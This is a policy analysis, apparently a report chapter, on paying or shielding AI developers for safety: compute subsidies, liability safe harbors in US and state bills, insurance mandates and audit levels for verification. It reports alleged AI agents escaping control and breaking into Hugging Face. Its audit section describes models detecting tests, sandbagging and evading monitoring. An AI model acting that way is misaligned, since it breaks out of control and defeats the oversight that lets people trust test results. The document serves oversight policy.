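Governments already subsidise compute, but mostly to help their industries grow. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, to computing subsidies for companies that provide services based on large AI models. Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and several other Chinese cities have similar programmes, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025).

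Qian and colleagues model how such subsidies affect a company that supplies an AI model and two firms that adapt it for their own customers. They judge the policy by how much consumers benefit. The subsidies help consumers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap, so falling chip prices could make the subsidies more useful over time. This measure leaves out catastrophic risk, so a subsidy that benefits consumers could still speed up a dangerous race.

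Beijing's programme is also far too small to influence a frontier developer. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, or about seven times the city's annual subsidy. The money makes more sense as support for smaller firms that adapt existing models.

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. Compared with a subsidy to a frontier developer, more of this compute should go to research that wouldn't otherwise have happened, because a university team with no chips has no compute of its own to move to a commercial model. The team's safety findings could help every developer, although some safety research also makes models more capable. But compute for outside researchers can't reward a developer for monitoring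 its own systems or postponing a release.

The United States came closest to rewarding frontier developers in this way with Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for AI data centres. Much of the order concerned sites for models that would match or surpass the best in the world, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025). In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025), Biden promised that some of the capacity would go to small businesses and startups.

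The order offered developers land, faster permits and help connecting to the electricity grid if they met conditions that included security and testing. Companies still had to pay the full cost of building and running the data centres, according to the American Public Power Association. The reward was therefore cheap for the government, but it could be valuable to developers, because even one with plenty of money may have to wait years for a site with enough power. Since the reward gave developers more computing capacity, its effect on total risk depended on whether the conditions made the resulting models safe enough to offset the faster development.

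President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, just over six months after it was signed and before anyone could see its effect. The new order, Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to set up financial support for qualifying data centre projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce. The next day, the Department of Energy selected four federal sites, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The government still offered companies land and might now also provide money, but it rewarded them for building data centres rather than for testing the models they train there.

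## Liability relief in exchange for safety practices

Governments can also reward developers with protection from lawsuits, which requires no upfront spending. In spring 2026, an OpenAI official testified in favour of an Illinois bill that offered such protection for the worst accidents AI could cause, but by mid-May the company had disowned that part of the bill. The value of the protection depends on what a developer would owe without it.

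### Negligence and strict liability

As of April 2026, no U.S. statute settled whether a developer is liable when someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing technology news site. Courts would have to apply general tort law, which mostly relies on negligence or strict liability.

Under negligence, victims win only if they prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. In theory, both rules lead to the same precautions. If $20 million of security work would prevent $50 million of expected harm, a developer facing strict liability does the work because it saves more than it costs, and one facing negligence claims does it because a court would consider skipping it unreasonable.

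Negligence is hard to prove in practice because victims must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and the records are inside the company. A developer that took reasonable care also owes nothing under negligence for the harm that remains, so it has no legal reason to train fewer models. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses driving to distinguish care from activity. Care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. Strict liability gives developers a reason both to take care and to limit their activity.

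### What a safe harbor is worth

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from a claim or penalty if it has met stated conditions. A developer deciding whether to meet them compares their cost with the liability they remove. If p is the chance of a successful claim, D the damages and r the share of the damages that the law takes away, the developer meets a standard costing c when:

c ≤ r × p × D

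The right-hand side replaces the payment s in the compliance condition. Suppose a standard costs $30 million to meet, compliance gives full protection from liability, and the chance of a claim is 1%. If the claim would be for $5 billion, the protection is worth $50 million and the developer meets the standard. At $2 billion, the protection is worth only $20 million, so the developer accepts the risk of liability instead.

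Nobody can measure a 1% chance of something that has never happened. If the possible claim is $5 billion, the offer is attractive when the chance is above 0.6%, and two sensible people at the same company could easily disagree about whether it is. Trout lists overconfidence among the biases of a young industry full of venture-backed startups. A founder who thinks disaster is nearly impossible won't spend much on liability protection. The keenest applicants would be developers that privately expect trouble, perhaps because of their own test results. Attracting them has an advantage, since their precautions matter most, but the state would also tend to give immunity to the developers of the most dangerous models.

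### When immunity replaces care

The calculation so far leaves out precautions that the standard doesn't require. Suppose the developer facing a 1% chance of a $5 billion claim could halve that chance with $10 million of extra testing. Suppose also that the $30 million standard consists of paperwork and doesn't reduce the risk. The table gives the developer's expected cost, including damages.

| What the developer does | No safe harbor | Full immunity | Relief from half the damages |
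|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Testing only | $35m | $35m | $35m |
| Standard only | $80m | $30m | $55m |
| Both | $65m | $40m | $52.5m |

The developer tests when there is no safe harbor, but under one that grants full immunity, it does the paperwork and stops testing, because testing no longer saves it money. Its compliance spending triples, the chance of disaster doubles, and the victims of a disaster get no compensation.

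A better standard would reverse this result. If the same $30 million reduced the chance of disaster to 0.2%, a developer without a safe harbor would still prefer the cheaper testing, which would cost it $35 million in total, compared with $40 million for the standard. Full immunity would lead it to adopt the standard, and expected harm would fall from $25 million to $10 million. So immunity makes the public safer only if the standard reduces risk by more than the precautions it displaces. Even then, immunity removes any financial reason to do more than the standard requires, and a standard for AI may be out of date within a year.

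Relief from half the damages preserves some of that reason, but in the table it is too small a reward for a $30 million standard. If the paperwork cost only $5 million, the developer would do both the paperwork and the testing, at an expected cost of $27.5 million. Partial relief therefore suits cheap conditions such as disclosure. An expensive standard needs something close to full immunity, which causes the greatest loss of other precautions.

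### Developers that can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages for a harm it causes. Liability gives such a firm less reason to take precautions, and immunity is worth less to it. Suppose the developer in the example has only $1 billion. A 1% chance of a $5 billion claim now costs it $10 million on average, because it can't lose more than it has. Full immunity would save it only that $10 million, so meeting the $30 million standard isn't worthwhile. The extra testing isn't worthwhile either, since it costs $10 million and halving the risk saves only $5 million.

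The largest developers could pay a $5 billion claim, but the worst harms feared from AI would cost far more. If a developer with $100 billion creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion but the developer's expected liability is at most $100 million. Liability therefore makes the developer account for at most a tenth of the expected harm. Trout adds that charity hazard, economists' term for a firm's expectation that the government will rescue it if it fails, similarly limits the losses the firm takes into account.

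Liability relief is worth most to developers when a harm is large but they could still pay for it. It is therefore poorly suited to the very worst cases, where damages would exceed what they could pay.

### Four earlier bargains

American legislators have traded legal protection for safety conditions before.

| Law | What firms received | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957), for nuclear power | A limit on total damages from one accident | Hold a federal licence, buy insurance and contribute after any operator's serious accident |
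| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Protection from many lawsuits, with a federal fund paying victims | Follow the terms of a federal licence, give proper warnings and report bad reactions |
| SAFETY Act (2002), for anti-terrorism products | Damages limited to the firm's insurance, and no punitive damages | Pass a government review of the product and carry insurance |
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | A defence to injury claims after a data breach | Keep a written security programme that reasonably follows a recognised framework |

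The nuclear law limits operators' liability much less than it might seem to. Operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Each plant carries its own insurance, and if damages exceed that, every reactor owner contributes to a shared fund. Operators' liability ends only when damages exceed the total available, roughly $16 billion. According to PPC Land, the insurance pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, far below the limit.

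Under US liability rules, each nuclear plant owner may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants within a year of Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. But federal regulators also became stricter after the accident, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the liability rules.

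Congress passed the vaccine law after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and injured people can claim from it without proving fault. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. That removed the legal pressure to exceed the standard, just as full immunity does in the table. Yet in the 1990s manufacturers replaced the old American whooping cough vaccine with one that had fewer side effects. Japan had used the newer type since 1981, and federal health officials recommended the change. Pressure from regulators, rather than the threat of lawsuits, therefore seems to have prompted the switch, but AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

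Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security examines evidence that a product works before granting any liability protection. Of the four, this comes closest to a condition that reduces risk. But the protection applies only after an act of terrorism, so courts have had few chances to test it.

Ohio's law is the closest parallel to the recent AI bills. No official checks a firm's security programme in advance, and the firm only has to show that it followed the framework if someone sues it after a breach. There seems to be no good evidence on whether breaches became rarer. Simply comparing firms that follow the framework with other firms would probably overstate the law's benefits, much as this kind of comparison does for OSHA's flag programme.

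None of these laws provides a clean test of whether relief makes firms more careful. In each one that limited liability for deaths and injuries, Congress also arranged for insurance or a public fund to pay the victims. The AI bills that offer immunity have no such fund.

### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, introduced by U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, is the narrowest of the AI proposals. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. If a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist but not the developer.

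To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards. The other is a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives, any guiding document that shaped its training, and the guidance given to human raters. The developer may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each omission in writing. It must also tell professionals about the product's known failures.

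The bill makes immunity conditional on publication, so a developer could report that its product fails one time in five and still be immune when it fails. The model card must be as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the requirement would become looser if every developer's card became vaguer. Still, the bill would bring out information that few developers now publish, such as their instructions to raters, and a doctor could use it to choose a better product.

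Developers lose the immunity if they act recklessly, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. They can also lose it if they fail to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a material new failure, but only if the missing update causes the harm. The bill set a start date of 1 December 2025, but Congress has not enacted it.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would exempt developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of compute from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that acted without meaningful human intervention and did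 something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer kept this protection unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report summarising its test results. These conditions were mainly about documents. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and security, but the bill set no maximum level of risk for a model, so a developer could write a lax protocol, follow it and be immune.

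The bill's alternatives made it even easier to qualify. A developer with a safety protocol could do so by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The five big developers that had already signed federal testing agreements may have needed to do little more than change some of the terms. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counted, and California already required large developers to publish one. The state would have given up victims' claims for billions of dollars in exchange for safety practices it was largely getting already.

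Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). In the same article, Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies doing highly dangerous work are usually liable for the harm it causes, whatever their state of mind, and that proving intent would be very hard where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it demanded so little in exchange for near-total protection.

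OpenAI at first supported SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping AI available to people and businesses. In May its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to consistent safety rules, and had stayed silent on the safe harbor. The sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had already said that sweeping relief was "highly unlikely" to survive. On 22 May the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee after its fourth deadline (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*).

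Illinois instead enacted a mandate, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed and Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Illinois got a stronger condition than SB 3444's with the support of both developers, which had disagreed about the liability shield, so it is unclear what the state would have gained by granting immunity.

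### California's SB 813 and its successors

Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have received civil immunity for harm the models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence, which means the developer would have to raise it in court and prove that it qualified.

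Senators soon weakened it. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), by May 2025 certification gave a developer only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

The idea came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent testing. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman argued that certified companies would meet a higher standard than the rest of the industry, which would reduce risk but not eliminate it (reported in Axios' *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Certification would reduce risk in this way if the certifier's standard is demanding and its inspections are reliable.

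The bill did not pass in 2025 and returned with a different emphasis. The version the California Legislature analysed in January 2026 proposed a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations". Both houses passed a later version on 30 August, 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. That version, which went to Governor Gavin Newsom for his decision, would direct the state to set up a framework for choosing these organisations, which would assess whether safeguards work as intended (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*).

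Other legislatures have taken up verification more cautiously. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law that orders a study of verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme, according to a Fathom announcement. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would license competing verifiers and hold both them and AI companies to the same standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", in the words of Fathom, which supports the bill. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 required developers to reduce that risk.

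### Proposals to increase liability

Many legislators and campaigners want to make developers easier to sue. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill for legislatures to copy. Its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage closely resembles SB 3444's, though it also counts 500 serious injuries or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above that threshold, whereas SB 3444 would have blocked most claims.

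The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a developer's labs. Under its bill, a developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its AI had acted unexpectedly, or use contracts to shift the cost to smaller companies. A developer that published its model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Ordinary software firms, universities and users would be exempt.

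The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would combine negligence and strict liability. A victim could win by proving either that the developer failed to take reasonable care or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the second case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". Breaking a relevant safety rule would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Following the rule would count in the developer's favour but would not protect it from liability outright, as a safe harbor would. Developers would therefore have a reason to follow the rule and to keep looking for dangers the rule missed.

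Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 also includes negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would fine developers at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations. In October a House Democrat proposed another draft to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced the day after SB 3444, would let people sue over defective design or poor warnings. Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals.

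Weil's objection to liability relief is that developers need the threat of lawsuits to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Relief is valuable to them only because it reduces that threat. If the law is so weak that they expect to pay $5 million, a shield is worth only $5 million to them, and they will do very little for safety in exchange. If they expect to pay $500 million, they might do a great deal in exchange, but the government would be giving up the strong reason to be careful that liability already gives them.

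A legislature could partly avoid this difficulty by raising liability before offering relief. Developers subject to strict liability might do a lot to return to a negligence standard, and the government could offer that standard only to those that pass a demanding audit. Developers that failed would face more liability than they do today, and those that passed would still be liable for negligence. None of the relief bills works this way. They offered protection from liability that courts had not yet established.

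### What supporters say in reply

Supporters of relief argue that uncertainty about liability is harmful. The RISE Act's findings state that unclear liability for AI errors discourages professionals from using helpful products. For example, a hospital might refuse a good diagnostic tool because nobody can tell who would pay when it fails. This concern is reasonable for ordinary products, where delay also causes deaths. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the law should encourage developers to hesitate before releasing a model that might kill 100 people.

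Liability relief doesn't guarantee developers legal certainty. SB 3444 waived its publication requirements if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from an earlier model. After a disaster, lawyers could argue for years about what the developer should have foreseen. A clear list of required precautions would give developers certainty even without immunity.

Disclosure is a better argument for liability relief. If the main obstacle to a negligence claim is that the evidence is inside the company, documents published before the accident may help victims and regulators more than a right to sue that they can't use. But SB 3444 would let developers redact those documents to protect trade secrets, and it would abolish the claims of the victims the documents would help most. The RISE Act has stricter rules on redaction and leaves patients and clients someone to sue. California's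 experience suggests that a mandate can get developers to publish at least the basic documents without any liability relief.

Defenders of liability relief can also propose partial protection, as SB 813's sponsors eventually did, by having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. Suppose this presumption cut the share of cases that victims of a careless developer win from half to a fifth. Certification would then remove 60% of the developer's expected damages, and the developer would still face the rest. This seems the most defensible form of relief. A court can ignore the certificate if a victim shows that the certifier missed something obvious, so a bad standard does less damage than under immunity. But victims are left with a hard case to prove, and the developer still has most of the evidence.

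### Insurance

Liability puts less pressure on firms that couldn't pay the damages they might owe, and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. According to PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time and suggested compulsory insurance as a middle course. Insurers would then have a reason to find out how large the risks are.

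The developer in the earlier example has $1 billion and might cause $5 billion of damage. If the law required it to insure the full $5 billion, a fair premium for a 1% chance of that damage would be $50 million. If testing halved the risk and the insurer could see that the developer had tested, the premium would fall to $25 million. The developer would spend $10 million on testing to save $25 million in premiums, although it wouldn't have tested to protect its own $1 billion. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had tested, it would charge the same premium either way, and the developer would have no reason to test.

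Insurance can make a firm more careful or less careful. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but didn't receive its money for the research, says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Insurers can inspect clients, charge risky ones more or refuse to cover them, and make clients pay part of each loss. They can also fund safety research. But insurers have sometimes set premiums too low in order to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information.

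Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the product's buyers. Customers punish a company whose product harms them, which gives it some reason to be careful, but the potential victims of an engineered virus are not its customers. Competition for market share, underfunded safety research and limited assets all leave frontier developers with too little incentive to take care, a problem that insurers could help correct.

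The insurance market is unlikely to correct it without help. Trout recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so want the other developers inspected, much as nuclear operators do. The mandate would bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the developer would still bear its own losses.

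The insurer would have so few clients, and no record of past catastrophes, that its prices would be partly guesswork for years. A mutual of rival developers might also be lenient with its owners, who would all like lower premiums. Weil, warning about the nuclear model, told Politico that experts have a reasonably clear idea of which regulations prevent nuclear accidents, but not of which would prevent AI accidents. He thought that if the government covered AI catastrophes without similar regulation, it would be close to giving up on preventing them.

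A developer that is immune from liability for a catastrophe has no liability to insure, so no insurer will inspect its safety measures. If a government wants to offer liability relief and keep outside scrutiny, the nuclear industry's rules are a better model than SB 3444, because they require operators to carry insurance and cap their liability far above ordinary claims.

### How large is the liability now?

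Developers already face lawsuits over their safety practices. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

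California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If each loss of control counted as one violation by each entity, 80 such incidents would bring $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the state also accuses the company of deceiving its users. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. Californian courts have counted this way before. In a case over pelvic implants, they treated individual marketing messages as violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

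Bonta's other demands could matter more than the penalties. He wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices he calls risky, and he wants a judge to order the company to change those practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to stop certain tests until they are safe could delay a model by weeks.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and dangerous advice from its chatbot. Florida's suit, filed in June, includes negligence and strict liability claims, names chief executive Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These are still allegations, but they suggest that developers' most immediate legal risk comes from state attorneys general and injured users.

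The relief bills would have done little about this risk. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of autonomous act that SB 3444 described, but it fell far short of the bill's threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The RISE Act wouldn't have applied because no professional was using the agents to serve a client. Both bills addressed damages claims, while California's suit seeks penalties and a change in behaviour.

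The value of a liability shield for catastrophes can only be guessed, because no court has decided whether a developer is strictly liable for what an autonomous agent does, or whether it must pay when a criminal uses its model to make a weapon. If courts rule for the victims, developers will be willing to do much more in exchange for relief than they are today. A state that grants immunity before those rulings may therefore ask for too little in return.

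## Checking that paid-for safety is real

Someone has to confirm that a developer earned its reward, whatever form the reward takes. A government can tie the reward to what the developer spends on safety, the procedures it follows, or how its models perform in tests. Developers can game all of these measures. The usual remedy is to use an outside auditor, but auditors have their own incentives.

### Paying for spending

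OpenAI's best-known safety pledge was too loosely worded to enforce. In July 2023 the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to that amount. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

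Four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

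According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI was still keeping its promise when it disbanded the team ten months after making it. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's stock of chips then doubled, the promised 20% would equal only 10% of the new total.

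A government that pays for safety compute would need a contract that states how many hours on which chips, and by when. The contract would also have to define safety work. The 1% to 2% went to a single team, but OpenAI had other people working on safety, so the company could reasonably have claimed a higher figure, depending on the definition.

Firms have exploited this kind of uncertainty before. China cut the corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that met several conditions, including spending at least a set share of their sales on research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that many firms reported spending just enough to qualify. These firms also reported unusually low administrative expenses, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those expenses as research. The researchers estimated that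 24% of reported research spending was relabelled. At that rate, a 25% tax credit would cost the government about 33 cents per dollar of real research, even if the credit prompted all of that research.

Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection to a subsidy, but he doubts that AI developers would exploit this difficulty. He argues that they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies, especially given the risk to their reputations.

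This is a fair argument about diverting money, but a developer can relabel existing work without diverting any. Suppose it already spends $400 million a year on training its models to follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. If it calls this safety research, a 25% credit earns it $100 million. It would have to pay accountants and lawyers, but it wouldn't have to change any of its projects. The risk to its reputation is small because the label is defensible.

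The Chinese estimate may not carry over to AI, though. Those firms had an unusually strong motive, since reaching the threshold cut the tax on all their profits. On the other hand, they were relabeling office costs, which are plainly not research, while a developer could argue in good faith that much of its work counts as safety. Arbel's plan includes audits, so he doesn't rely on developers' good sense alone.

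### Paying for procedures

Officials can easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but the frameworks vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A flat payment for publishing a framework would have given Anthropic and Cohere the same amount.

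The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Matching the best peer on each governance criterion would have earned 75%, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Payments might achieve a lot in governance, because a government can easily see whether a company has appointed a risk officer or set up an audit team.

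Other weaknesses would make a framework a poor basis for a contract. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. A government that paid in full on publication would have no payment left to withhold if the next version were weaker.

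It could pay for a higher score instead, but the scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is good or the company keeps it. A developer could therefore earn more by rewriting the document without changing its safety practices. HITECH had a similar weakness when it judged hospitals by the number of secure emails they sent.

### Paying for results

Many safety tests mostly measure a model's general capability. Arbel cites studies that found a strong correlation between models' scores on safety benchmarks (standardised tests) and their general capability. A more capable model tends to score higher even if its developer has made no special effort on safety. If a government paid developers for each extra point, they would collect money for the larger models they were going to train anyway.

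The government could try to pay only for safety improvements that greater capability doesn't explain. If safety scores typically rise by 10 points from one generation of models to the next and one developer's score rises by 13, the government would pay that developer for 3 points. But with so few developers, nobody can be sure that the typical rise is 10 points rather than 12, and the extra 3 points might be due to chance.

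Developers can also train a model on the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluators' data. It recommends that auditors keep their tests private and consider planting recognisable data in them to detect later whether a model has learned from it. Even an honest test shows only the failures that testers found, so a government can rely on a failed test much more than on a passed one.

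Tests are becoming less reliable because of how models respond to them. Some recent models produce text saying that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with real users. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to stay below a safety threshold. Reading a model's written reasoning can expose some of this, but that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Brundage and colleagues expect that as systems become more complex, their solutions will be hard to understand even for someone who can read the reasoning. A developer could therefore act in good faith and still be paid for a model that isn't safe.

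### What an auditor could confirm

An auditor with access to a company's records, staff and unreleased models could catch some of this. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What could escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
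| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of a model's inner workings, staff interviews, and records of decisions and computing use | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

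They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

AAL-1 seems too weak to support a large payment, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor also sees records of how the company allocates its computing power, which would have been enough to find that a team promised 20% was getting 2%. But AAL-2 can't rule out a hidden training run. If a government lends a developer chips for safety work and worries that the developer will move its own chips to capability research, it would want something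 closer to AAL-3.

Better audits cost little compared with the payments they protect. Suppose a certificate is worth $100 million to a developer, and a weak audit passes 40% of developers that fall short and fails 10% of those that comply. By Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's formula, the developer's incentive to comply is then only $50 million. A stricter audit that passed only 10% of those that fall short would raise it to $80 million, for perhaps a few million dollars in extra fees. The same applies to liability relief. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off.

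They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a good report on its best-known model can mislead if staff are using a riskier one internally. They propose that a certificate should lapse when a change to a developer's systems undermines the auditor's conclusions, because developers keep changing those systems. Payments should then stop too, which is easier if the government pays quarterly than if it has already paid a lump sum.

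An auditor with such deep access to a model could leak its weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive information. These precautions would slow audits and limit who could do them, when skilled auditors are already scarce. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI safety. If a government attached large payments to audits before more people had trained for the work, many of the audits would probably be rushed.

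### Problems that developers report themselves

As with livestock disease, a payment scheme also has to make honest reporting worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues briefly mention a type of safe harbor for this purpose. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. They don't work out the details for AI developers. Their full recommendation would protect auditors and outside researchers from lawsuits and from losing access to a model when they test it in good faith.

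The reduction in fines for developers that report their own violations would have to be large. Suppose a violation carries a $100 million fine and a developer that hides it has a 20% chance of getting caught. Hiding it costs $20 million on average, so the developer will report it only if the fine falls by more than 80%. In general, the percentage reduction has to exceed the developer's chance of getting away with it.

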